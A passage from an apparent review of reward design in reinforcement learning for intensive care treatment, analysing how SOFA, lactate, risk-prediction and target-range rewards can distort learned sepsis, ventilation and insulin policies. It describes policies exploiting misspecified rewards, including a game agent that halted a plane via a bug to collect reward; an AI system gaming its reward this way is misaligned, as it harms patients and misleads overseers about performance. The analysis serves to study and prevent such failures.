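Whether a trained policy exploits this flaw in the incentive depends on the data and the algorithm. The records would have to contain doses that led to slower clearance in otherwise similar patients, and the algorithm would have to depart from usual care to choose them. A strongly pessimistic algorithm may never do so, but one that relies on value estimates for rare treatments is more likely to. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes the problem with rare treatments in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator that uses the same three terms. A few treatments occurred only a handful of times in its data and always ended well, so they looked like guaranteed cures in the simulator. GYMIC's developers proposed an extra penalty on high doses, partly to contain this problem.

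Wu and colleagues train their model inside a learned simulator, where it can try doses that clinicians did not give, which in principle makes the reward easier to exploit. They multiply the total reward by 0.1 and clip it to between −2 and 2, which limits the gain from exploitation unevenly. On the original scale the limits are −20 and 20, so a survivor, who starts from 15, can gain at most 5 points from the intermediate rewards. A patient who dies starts from −15 and could gain the full 4.09 from a lactate cycle.

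### A score that counts treatment as illness

Using SOFA to choose vasopressors creates another problem, because the cardiovascular part of the score depends partly on the dose. In the standard version, a patient with a mean blood pressure of at least 70 mmHg and no vasopressor gets 0 points, and one with a lower pressure and no vasopressor gets 1. Any dose of norepinephrine gives at least 3 points, and a dose above 0.1 μg/kg/min gives 4. This makes sense as a measure of illness, since a patient who needs the drug to maintain blood pressure is sicker than one who doesn't. But it also means that changing the treatment can change the score directly. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) state this dependence explicitly in *MedGym*, a benchmark for treatment algorithms.

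Suppose a patient has a pressure of 60 and is not on a vasopressor. The clinician starts norepinephrine at 0.08 μg/kg/min and the pressure rises to 72. The cardiovascular score goes from 1 to 3, which brings a penalty of 0.25 under the 2017 reward. The penalty for leaving the patient untreated at 60 is only 0.025. Stopping the drug later immediately reverses the 0.25 penalty, whether or not the patient still needs the drug. If the pressure then drops to 60 again, the score returns to 1.

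If the patient comes off the drug before the record ends, the penalty and the later reward cancel. If the drug is still running when the record ends, the penalty remains. For a patient on a high dose it can reach 0.5, equivalent to 1.7 percentage points of survival. That is much larger than the plausible effect of a single dosing decision, estimated above at about 0.25 points. But if the vasopressor improves blood flow and lactate falls by 1, the lactate term adds 1.52, which more than offsets the penalty.

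MedGym's own sepsis reward has a stronger version of the problem. It penalizes the SOFA level throughout treatment and separately penalizes the vasopressor dose, so the same dose counts twice. The sepsis state includes oxygen measurements, bilirubin, consciousness, urine output and lactate, but not blood pressure, so the reward can't directly credit a vasopressor for raising blood pressure. In the simplified equations behind the simulator, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output. A neural network fitted to each patient's record can correct these equations, so the simulator may still capture some of the benefit. Wang, Kawano and colleagues present MedGym as a way to compare algorithms, not as a model of real treatment effects, and its dose recommendations should be read that way.

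The equations also include dilution of lactate by intravenous fluids, so a reward for falling lactate could favour extra fluid even when the fall is weak evidence of recovery.

It is hard to tell how much the dose trap affects learned policies. The 2017 policy used vasopressors sparingly, as the trap would encourage, but so did the clinicians it learned from. The policy in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) would have given vasopressors to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours, compared with 10.7% in the records, even though its reward put much more weight on SOFA. Other influences on a policy can therefore outweigh the trap's incentive.

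Some teams add a rule that counteracts the SOFA term's penalty for starting a vasopressor. Wu and colleagues subtract 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines, one of which requires a vasopressor when blood pressure stays below 65 after adequate fluids. In that situation, the penalty for withholding the drug is far larger than any SOFA penalty for starting it could be.

### Charging for the level of SOFA

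Wang, Zhao and colleagues' reward covers the first 24 hours in two-hour steps. It subtracts 0.1 × SOFA at every step and 1 for each one-point rise in SOFA. It also includes a lactate term and a final reward of ±25. The printed lactate term subtracts a value from itself, presumably a misprint. In this reward, a one-point fall in SOFA counts as much as a 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, compared with 0.4 percentage points in the 2017 version.

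The penalty on the SOFA level does not cancel, so it accumulates for as long as the record continues. A patient who stays at a SOFA score of 10 loses 1 point per step. Suppose such a patient dies early under one policy, while another policy keeps the patient alive for ten more steps with some chance of survival. The second policy incurs 10 more points of penalty. If the rewards for survival and death differ by 50 points, the second policy scores higher only when the chance of survival is above 20%, and below that the early death scores higher. This calculation ignores the other terms and discounting, but the fault is serious in a reward meant for the sickest patients.

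*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) replaces the raw SOFA score with tanh(SOFA − 6), because mortality rises sharply above a score of 6. The term's weight must be negative for high scores to be penalised. Each time step with a score above 6 then receives a penalty, and each one below 6 receives a bonus. The term therefore favours ending the record for severely ill patients and prolonging it for mild cases. It also barely responds to changes among the sickest patients, because tanh flattens at high scores. A fall in SOFA from 18 to 9 hardly changes the term, while a fall from 7 to 5 moves it from 0.76 to −0.76 before weighting. A separate term for the change in SOFA partly compensates for this.

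A penalty on the SOFA level is much safer when all records have the same length, because a policy cannot avoid the penalty by ending the record early. MedGym's sepsis task does this by averaging over a fixed period. Its reward has no separate term for survival, so lowering the SOFA score is the goal itself rather than shaping toward another goal.

### Smoothing the score

SOFA changes in whole points, which can hide real improvement. In *TECM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example that platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1, while 99 scores 2, although 102 is much closer to 99 than to 149. *TECM* replaces the steps with smooth curves, and its reward is simply the decrease in the resulting score, called cxSOFA.

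Smoothing the SOFA score gives earlier feedback and does not affect whether the reward is potential-based. A policy that controls vasopressors could still lower the score by withholding them, because the cardiovascular curve still starts at 3 points for any dose of norepinephrine. Liu and colleagues' policy chooses heparin doses, so it cannot lower the score this way.

The weights are more worrying. The reward includes −15 at the step before a death, no bonus for survival, and a full point for each one-point fall in cxSOFA. A one-point fall therefore adds as much reward as raising the chance of survival by about 6.7 percentage points, which is 16 times the equivalent figure for the 2017 reward. Mortality in this study was only 1.83%, so preventing every death would raise the average reward by about 0.27, the same as lowering the average final cxSOFA by 0.27 points. Most of what the algorithm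 learns from this reward must be about organ scores rather than mortality.

### Bonuses for staying in a target range

Other rewards are higher when vital signs stay within limits. For patients on ventilators, Xu, Perera and colleagues reward an oxygen saturation of 94 to 98% and a mean blood pressure of 70 to 80 mmHg. The reward adds a measurement's full weight when it is in range and subtracts half that weight when it is not.

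This adds reward for every step a patient is held steady. Suppose both weights are 1 and the final reward is ±15. Each step with both measurements in range adds 2, so three extra steps add 6 points, as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in the probability of survival. If the record ends when the patient comes off the ventilator, the reward favors delaying that. When both measurements are out of range, each step subtracts 1, which favors ending the record sooner.

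The sharp thresholds also cause trouble. Blood pressures of 40 and 68 get the same penalty, so raising the pressure from 40 to 68 earns nothing, even though it could save a life. Raising it from 68 to 70, a change close to measurement error, earns 1.5. *POPCORN* (2020) handles low blood pressure better. Its penalty deepens as pressure falls below 65, with changes in slope at 60 and 55, and its reward allows lower pressures in patients who produce enough urine. Clinicians reason similarly, since adequate urine suggests that the kidneys are getting enough blood.

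Even with a well-chosen range, a target bonus is based on the assumption that reaching the range helps. Komorowski and colleagues note that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. A target bonus would reward excess fluid as soon as it raised the pressure, while the later harm could be reflected only in the final reward. Using the range as a potential, set to zero at the end of the episode, would avoid this problem.

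The table compares how these rewards treat a patient whose condition is not changing.

| Reward | Each step with no change | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | −0.025 if SOFA is above zero | Ending the record, very slightly |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | −0.1 × SOFA | Ending the record |
| tanh(SOFA − 6) | Charge above 6, bonus below 6 | Ending it for severe cases, prolonging it for mild ones |
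| Liu and colleagues | 0 | Neither |
| MedGym, sepsis task | −SOFA and a dose penalty | Neither, as the length is fixed |
| Xu, Perera and colleagues, ventilation | Bonus in range, charge outside | Prolonging it in range, ending it outside |

### The case for these rewards

The strongest argument for these rewards is that clinicians already use SOFA and lactate at the bedside and know what they mean, so they can question a weight or a threshold in a way they could not question a neural network's output. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) prefers SOFA to mortality because it gives immediate and more detailed feedback.

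The large final reward also limits the damage in the 2017 version. A ten-point difference in the last SOFA score can outweigh at most about 4 percentage points of survival, which is tolerable if the treatments differ greatly. This limit is less adequate for small differences between doses, and the final reward does not provide the same protection against the lactate term.

Xu, Perera and colleagues found that higher estimated returns go with lower predicted mortality under the clinicians' own policy, and they take this as validation of the intermediate rewards. But the return includes a large reward for survival, so it would probably be higher when predicted mortality is lower even if the intermediate rewards were useless. A more informative test would leave out the survival reward.

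In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) train their policies with the 2017 coefficients but evaluate them only on survival, scoring +1 if the patient lives and −1 if the patient dies. This keeps the training reward out of the evaluation, but the policies may still have learned worse treatment from the lactate term.

None of these advantages depends on the faulty terms. A designer could keep both measures by using potential-based shaping with Φ = −0.125 × SOFA − 0.5 × lactate, capping lactate at some high level and setting the terminal potential to zero. The lactate cycle would then add no net reward, and slow and fast recovery would receive the same total reward before the outcome. The dose trap would no longer change which treatment is best, provided the vasopressor dose is part of the state, though it could still mislead the algorithm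 early in training. Any reward for lower organ failure scores as a goal in themselves would have to move to the base reward.

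## How changing the reward changes the treatment that is learned

A faulty reward term favors worse treatment, but an algorithm trained on hospital records may never learn to recommend that treatment. Several teams have tested how much the reward matters by changing it while keeping the patients and the algorithm as similar as they could. The recommended doses often change a good deal. Showing that patients would be worse off is much harder, and the experiments that have measured worse outcomes used simulators.

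### Adding predicted risk to a survival reward

The cleanest comparison using patient records comes from Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states, and applied the same Q-learning method with two rewards. The first reward was +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The second added to this the fall in the patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour step. With this addition, the average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 mL per step.

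The policy changed most when patients did not meet the criteria for sepsis, although everyone in the cohort met them at some point. It also recommended the largest fluid volumes less often during sepsis and septic shock. It recommended vasopressors less often overall, but recommended the higher doses slightly more often for patients who had sepsis without shock. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues think the cut in fluids may be sensible, since patients who have recovered from sepsis may not need more.

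This added reward could change the best policy because it is not exact potential-based shaping: like the SOFA term in the 2017 reward, it has no final step that cancels the last potential. Without discounting, a policy that lowers the last predicted risk from 30% to 10% gains 0.2, the same as it would gain by raising survival by 10 percentage points. The risk model also uses more detail than the 200 states contain, so even with that final step, the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy would not fully apply to those states.

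The team judged the result partly by agreement with clinicians. The algorithm rejected a recorded dose if its estimated value was below that of the recommended dose with 99% confidence. It rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' doses under the survival reward and 64.0% with the addition to that reward. The lower figure is weak evidence of better treatment, because each policy's rejections depend on values computed under its own reward, and less certain estimates could also have reduced them. Clinicians may also be wrong about fluids, which is the reason for studying the question.

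### Long-term rewards and high fluid doses

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* compared policies trained with short-term and long-term rewards on data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The short-term reward was the hourly improvement in the predicted log-odds of surviving 30 days. The long-term rewards combined one-year survival with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, with a constant C setting the balance between them. Every long-term policy recommended high fluid doses more often than the short-term one. With C = 100, the policy recommended the largest dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% under the short-term reward and 10% among clinicians. This is unexpected because the harm from fluids can be delayed, so a short-term reward would seem more likely to encourage them.

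Random variation in training probably doesn't explain this. When the team retrained the short-term version from five random starting points, the share of largest doses ranged only from 6% to 14%. But the long-term policies varied more between restarts, and more than the reward differed between the two versions. The team stopped long-term training after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 to prevent overfitting, and chose among the restarts by their Q-values because the off-policy estimate it used for the short-term version was not feasible.

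The long-term reward has an odd feature too. The printed formula is

U = log(1 + (M − Y)/C) for patients who lived at least a year

U = log(1 + H/8760) for everyone else,

where M is the worst possible SOFA score, Y is the score at the end of the stay and H is the number of hours survived. With M = 24 and C = 100, a survivor can score at most log 1.24. A patient who dies after about 88 days scores more than that. Taken literally, this reward prefers many late deaths to survival. The paper describes a large C as making survival time all that matters, so the printed formula may not be the one the team ran. Either way, the 40% figure is poor evidence that caring about long-term survival leads to more fluid.

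The short-term reward has no separate term for survival, so the algorithm learns to improve a model's prediction. Whether that is a good goal depends on the model, so this reward is not a neutral baseline either.

The study compared how often the policies recommended each dose and did not assess which policy was best. It also found that other choices mattered at least as much as the reward. Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state raised the average recommended fluid dose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. A team that changed the reward and the state together would have trouble telling which had changed the treatment.

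### A penalty for low blood pressure

In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri built two decision models from 20,496 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. One model's reward depended only on 90-day mortality, while the other's also included a penalty when mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg, a target clinicians use every day. For patients with low pressure, the treatment learned with the penalty involved less fluid and more frequent use of aggressive vasopressor doses.

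One would expect the penalty to have this effect, because vasopressors raise blood pressure quickly and the penalty stops once the reading passes 65, whatever the drug does to the patient later. But the change could be an improvement, since clinicians disagree about when to move from fluids to vasopressors.

The policy trained with the penalty scored higher, with a 95% lower bound of 88.64 on its estimated value, compared with 86.01 for the other policy. Drudi and colleagues note that it did so despite a more penalising reward, which suggests that they scored each policy under its own reward. If both rewards value survival on the same scale, this puts the policy trained with the penalty at a disadvantage, because removing the penalties could only raise its score.

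However, a policy trained only on mortality should do best on mortality. If it does not, either the penalty made learning easier or the estimates are too noisy to separate the policies. A difference of 2.6 between lower bounds is not enough to tell which. A lower bound also rises when a policy stays closer to the clinicians' choices, because more records then match it and the estimate becomes more precise.

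### Scores under different rewards

Policies trained on different rewards usually can't be compared meaningfully by scoring each under its own reward. Suppose two policies both have 80% survival, worth 60 points on a scale of ±100, but one policy's reward also adds a point for every step with blood pressure in range. Over 18 steps, that policy could score up to 78 without saving any more patients than the other. Potential-based shaping is an exception, because the shaped score differs from the original by the average starting potential, which researchers can calculate and add back. For other rewards, the simplest solution is to score every policy on survival alone.

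This problem may affect the comparison of seven sepsis rewards in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023), which used data from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients in hourly steps. Each reward was a weighted sum of changes in clinical measurements, with no separate term for survival. An algorithm learned the weights along with the policy.

| Changes in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
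|---|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA, a shorter version | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All of these | 0.155 | 12.2% |
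| Clinicians | −0.029 | 14.5% |

Taken at face value, the choice of reward changes mortality by almost six percentage points, more than researchers hope to find for a treatment in most critical care trials. The recommended treatments seem to differ much less than the mortality figures. All seven policies most often chose medium doses of both fluids and vasopressors, while clinicians most often chose high doses of both. Overall, the policies recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

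To get the mortality figures, Yu and Huang estimated each policy's return and converted it to a mortality rate using a curve that relates Q-values to deaths in the records. They do not say which reward they used to calculate the returns. If they used each policy's own reward, the mortality figures depend on the size of the reward weights, which is arbitrary. Halving every weight in the best reward would leave its policy unchanged but halve its return to 0.115, which corresponds to a mortality of about 12.8% instead of 11.3%.

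The table has only one return for the clinicians, although they would have a different one under each reward. This could mean that Yu and Huang scored everyone under a common reward, which would make the returns comparable. Even then, the conversion assumes that a higher Q-value causes lower mortality, but sicker patients may simply have lower Q-values and die more often. The experiment shows that seven plausible rewards lead to different estimates, but it gives little reason to prefer the one at 11.3%.

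### Ventilator settings

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how policies trained with one reward scored under others. They used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from the Dutch ICU Data Warehouse, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The algorithm chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Its reward combined hourly measures of gas exchange with a final reward for survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. The team gave the hourly part six weights, from 0.25 to 8, and re-scored each promising policy under the five weights it had not been trained with.

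The study trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under their own reward, but 44% of those failed when the reward weights changed. A team that evaluated policies only on the training reward would have accepted thousands that depended on one balance between gas exchange and outcomes.

The range of weights is wide. According to the study's appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, each hour with a good ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air (above 300) adds 3 points before weighting. The best final outcome, an early discharge home, adds 300. Ignoring discounting, 13 hours with a good ratio add more than that at a weight of 8. At a weight of 0.25, it would take more than 400 hours, which is longer than the average stay of 12.8 days.

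Passing this test is still limited evidence, because all six rewards have the same components. As printed, the reward penalises a rise of more than 20% in an oxygen ratio below 300 and rewards an equivalent fall. This is backwards unless the team measured the change from the later reading to the earlier one. The final reward also penalises a death in intensive care by 300 points in the first 72 hours but by only 100 between days 7 and 28, so a policy can score higher by delaying a death that treatment cannot prevent. Changing the weight on the hourly part would not reveal either problem.

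The test also does little to stop policies from scoring well by luck. With over 100,000 policies and roughly 335 test admissions, some policies will match the doses of a few patients who happened to do well. Importance weights depend on the policy and not on the reward, so the same lucky patients count heavily under all six versions of the reward. One policy that passed both rounds of scoring and ranked in the top tenth was biased against a specific combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. Roggeveen and colleagues found this by inspecting the Q-values for each action, and concluded that such a bias could rule the model out for clinical use. The paper does not report how the recommended settings changed as the weight on gas exchange increased, which would have been the most useful result here.

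Changing the reward does not always help. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) used two methods to add ventilation guidelines to an algorithm trained on MIMIC-III: shaping rewards that encouraged desirable patient conditions, and filters that blocked settings the guidelines prohibit. They judged the policies by estimated returns linked to 90-day survival and by how often the policies chose a safe setting. The filters made the policies safer with little reduction in the estimated return, but shaping had "no positive effect".

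If the guideline rewards were potential-based, the theory roughly predicts their lack of measured benefit, because they could not change the best policy and offline learning has no exploration for them to guide. If they were ordinary bonuses, they may have been too small to matter, or the evaluation may have been too imprecise to show a benefit, since the effective sample size was low for the learned policies. The filter's success is less surprising because it removes unsafe settings by construction.

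*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes both the ventilation reward and how the algorithm handles ventilator settings, some of which are continuous and some discrete. Comparing the whole system with earlier ones would therefore not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Vasopressor doses that jump

The 2017 sepsis reward does not penalise sudden dose changes, although stopping a vasopressor abruptly can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure and starting a high dose can disturb the heart rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with that reward, using death within 90 days as the final outcome. They then looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level, a change of about 0.79 μg/kg/min in one four-hour step.

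| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients with a maximum jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of steps with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated return | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The original policy had the highest estimated return and by far the most jumps. Only 57 of the 2,160 test patients had such a jump, so the records contain little evidence about what happens when jumps are routine, and an evaluation based on those records could easily miss the harm.

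Jia and colleagues obtained their modified policy by changing the patient's state and the training loss, leaving the reward unchanged. They included the change from the previous dose in the state and added a penalty on large dose jumps to the loss. The penalty depends on which dose has the highest Q-value, and a small change in the network usually leaves that dose the same. As written, the penalty therefore provides almost no gradient for standard training, so the new information in the state may account for most of the difference in the policy.

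Large jumps in the recommended dose are hard to attribute to the reward when the policy does not know the previous dose, because it cannot deliberately stay close to that dose even if the reward penalises jumps. The recommendations are also for patients whose earlier doses clinicians chose. Following the policy from the start would lead to different patient states, which could produce more or fewer jumps.

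### Insulin in a simulator

Glucose control offers a better test because a simulator can show what happens to the patient. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes that extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The algorithm sets a new insulin dose every five minutes, using the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

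In their version, the proxy reward measured the risk of dangerous glucose levels, and the true goal was to minimise the patient's expected costs, including $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by low blood sugar and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the health risk more than smaller ones, but their treatment used more insulin and cost the patient more overall. At these prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that in extra insulin for each visit they prevented.

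This is over-treatment only in a financial sense. Many patients would gladly pay for the lower risk, and Pan and colleagues present the goal as that of someone who cannot afford to. The text does not give the size of the extra cost. The example mostly shows that a reward based on one clinical number puts no limit on anything it leaves out, which in a hospital could be side effects instead of money.

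*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the two goals. Its true reward measures the patient's health, and its proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The proxy still looks reasonable under an ordinary treatment policy because it correlates with the true reward there. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the ordinary policy. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

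| Policy | True health reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy | −599.0 |
| Cost proxy, kept close to the ordinary doses | −74.8 |
| Cost proxy, kept close to the ordinary patient states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true health reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy reward made the health penalty more than eight times as large, although the proxy had tracked health well enough under the ordinary policy. The penalty's units do not translate directly into hospital admissions or deaths, but the loss is clearly severe.

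This weakens a common defence of shaped rewards, which is that they correlate with survival in the records. Pan and colleagues also found that optimising a proxy could reduce the true reward even when the two were strongly correlated. The correlation in the records describes the treatments that clinicians gave, and an algorithm may earn its extra reward by choosing different ones.

Staying close to the usual doses did not solve the problem. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can look almost normal from one dose to the next while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Also penalising the policy for reaching unusual patient states worked much better. This matters for hospital work because methods such as batch-constrained Q-learning mainly restrict individual doses. However, Laidlaw and colleagues trained with free access to the simulator and left offline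 algorithms to future work. They also report results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a hospital team could not observe.

They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the ordinary policy, and D measures how far the new policy's states and doses depart from the ordinary ones. Both improvements are in standard deviations under the ordinary policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5. If D is 0.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.25. If D is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the policy might be worse than ordinary treatment. To use this formula, a hospital team would need to know r, which requires a measure of the true goal at every step, and a team with that measure would have little need for the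 proxy.

### Four kinds of distortion

The table sorts the ways in which a reward could distort treatment by the strongest evidence for each.

| Distortion | Evidence that policies do it | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Over-treatment to normalise a number | More insulin in simulation; more aggressive vasopressor doses on records | Higher costs in simulation |
| Under-treatment to save cost | Too little insulin in simulation | Much worse health reward in simulation |
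| Holding a patient steady to collect reward | None in patients or patient simulators | Argued only |
| Sudden dose changes | Frequent on records, but not clearly due to the reward | Argued from how the drugs work |

Added rewards can lower doses as well as raise them. Rewarding a fall in predicted risk reduced fluids in the study by Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, and the blood pressure penalty reduced fluids while increasing vasopressor doses. Whether doses rise or fall depends on which treatment changes the rewarded or penalized measure fastest and on which patients received that treatment in the records.

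The strongest evidence that a reward can lead to under-treatment comes from simulation, where the reward explicitly included the price of insulin. Clinical rewards can also penalise treatment. Those based on the SOFA score can do so indirectly, because the score adds points for vasopressors, and some other rewards penalise the dose directly. No experiment described here has shown that these penalties make a sepsis policy withhold a drug from patients who need it.

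The evidence is weakest that a changed reward teaches a policy to hold a patient steady. Any bonus for each hour in range creates an incentive to do so, because the total grows with the number of hours, and agents in other settings have exploited similar incentives. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in a video game for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, and they collected the reward without flying anywhere. A ventilator policy has fewer ways to stall, but it could delay weaning.

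These categories cover only distortions in which the algorithm finds a treatment that actually raises the reward, so they also leave out rewards that mainly reflect how ill a patient was before treatment, which is the concern in the stroke study.

No one has yet observed a learned policy following the incentive created by the lactate cycle. Researchers could test for this fairly easily in a sepsis simulator that tracks survival. They could train the same algorithm with and without the lactate term, run both policies on the same simulated patients, and compare deaths. The result would depend on how realistically the simulator models lactate, but it would measure any loss in survival rather than changes in the reward.

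## When the reward measures how ill the patient already was

A patient's outcome depends heavily on how ill they were before treatment began. Xu and colleagues point out that a robust patient may survive poor care while a very ill one may die despite good care, so any reward based on outcomes partly measures how ill the patient already was. This does no harm by itself, because every policy faces the same patients, but it becomes a problem when clinicians treat sicker patients differently and the algorithm cannot fully tell which patients those were. Rewards built from a model's predicted risk of death have another problem, because the prediction depends on how clinicians treated the patients in the training data.

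### Rewards from a mortality predictor

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the survival reward with a predicted risk. They trained a small neural network on MIMIC-III sepsis records to estimate the probability f that a patient would die, using only the current measurements. The reward for each four-hour step is the fall in the log-odds of death:

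r = L(current) − L(next), where L = log( f / (1 − f) ).

The printed formula has an extra factor of f in one term, presumably a misprint. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. But log-odds give much more weight to changes in risk when the risk is low. A fall from 2% to 1% gives a reward of 0.70, almost as much as the 0.80 for a fall from 69% to 50%.

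Rewarding lower log-odds of death can favour a worse treatment even if the predictor is perfect. Suppose one treatment brings every patient's risk down to 10%, while another brings half of them to 1% and leaves the other half at 30%. The second treatment leads to more deaths, 15.5% against 10%, but it earns the higher reward because its average log-odds are lower, at −2.72 against −2.20.

The reward looks like potential-based shaping with Φ = −L, but it omits the discount factor from the difference, doesn't set the final potential to zero, and has no separate reward for survival. Exact shaping with no base reward would give every policy the same return from a given starting state, so the algorithm would have nothing to learn. Here the algorithm learns from the part of the return that doesn't cancel, which is mostly the predicted risk at the last recorded step.

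Much therefore depends on the predictor, which was 73.1% accurate on test data. Only 12.2% of the cohort died, so predicting survival for everyone would be 87.8% accurate on a representative sample. The comparison may be unfair, because Peng and colleagues balanced deaths and survivors in the training data and may have done the same in the test data. But even on a balanced test set, 73.1% is modest accuracy for a predictor used to set rewards.

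### Risk under whose treatment?

Riachi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the predicted probability of death depends on the clinicians' policy and may differ under the new one. Suppose patients whose blood pressure is normal at the end of the record have a 5% risk of death, because most of them reached that pressure by recovering. A new policy reaches the same pressure with high vasopressor doses while the infection spreads. Its patients also have a predicted risk of 5%, but 30% of them die. Another policy treats the infection and leaves the pressure slightly low. Its patients have a predicted risk of 10%, and 10% of them die.

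With the predicted risk as the reward, the first policy scores 0.75 higher than the second, although its mortality is three times as high. If the reward is instead +100 for survival and −100 for death, with the same predictions used as an exact potential, the first policy scores 40 and the second 80 without discounting, up to a shared constant. The predictor makes the same errors in both cases, but they cancel only when its predictions are used as a potential.

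The objection is weaker if clinicians take over when the record ends. They then choose the rest of the patient's treatment, so it makes sense to base the prediction on their past results. The prediction can still be wrong if patients treated under the new policy reach familiar measurements in an unfamiliar way.

Peng and colleagues trained a neural network policy on this reward. It recommended the top dose level of both fluids and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as clinicians did. They also built a policy that copies the treatment of similar patients who survived, and it recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did. They think the survivors among similar patients were probably healthier and needed less treatment. They attribute the network's high doses partly to the failings of neural networks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

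A mixture of the two policies had an estimated return of 5.03 or 5.72, depending on a choice made in the evaluation, compared with 3.76 for clinicians. These returns are sums of changes in predicted log-odds, so they are not evidence about deaths, and Peng and colleagues say they could not have evaluated the policies reliably on mortality. The scale is also puzzling because, without discounting, a return of 3.76 would mean that clinicians reduced the average patient's predicted odds of death about 43-fold.

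*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) uses the level of the log-odds, rather than the change, as the cost at every step, so baseline illness is counted repeatedly. Over the paper's planning horizon of five four-hour steps, with γ = 0.9, a patient whose risk stays at 40% has a total cost of −1.7, and one whose risk stays at 10% has a total cost of −9.0. This gap of 7.3 exists before any treatment has had an effect.

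The gap doesn't affect how the planner compares treatments for one patient over a fixed number of steps, but it changes a policy's score when researchers reweight whole hospital stays, because a policy that happens to match the treatment of healthier patients will look better. Longer stays also lower the total penalty for any patient whose risk is below 50%, since the log-odds are then negative.

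### Sicker patients get more treatment

Severity can reverse a comparison between treatments, as in this invented example. A drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 40% to 32% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. There are 500 severe and 500 mild cases, and clinicians give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
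| Deaths, severe cases | 32% | 40% | −8 points |
| Deaths, mild cases | 4% | 5% | −1 point |
| Deaths, all patients in one state | 28.9% | 11.4% | +17.5 points |
| Deaths minus expected deaths, all patients | −1.5 points | +1.2 points | −2.8 points |

If the patient's state separates severe from mild cases, the algorithm makes the first two comparisons and correctly favours the drug. Otherwise, the drug appears to more than double mortality, and the algorithm would recommend withholding it and give that bad policy a high estimated value. Because the algorithm picks whichever treatment looks better, such errors tend to make the learned policy look better than it is.

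The last row subtracts each patient's expected risk under the clinicians' usual treatment, which is 33.6% for severe cases and 4.9% for mild ones. This restores the right sign, but the estimated benefit is only 2.8 points, compared with a true average of 4.5 across these patients, because the expected risks already include some of the drug's effect. If the state had distinguished severe from mild cases, the subtraction would not have changed the estimated benefit in either group, because it would have lowered the treated and untreated figures by the same amount.

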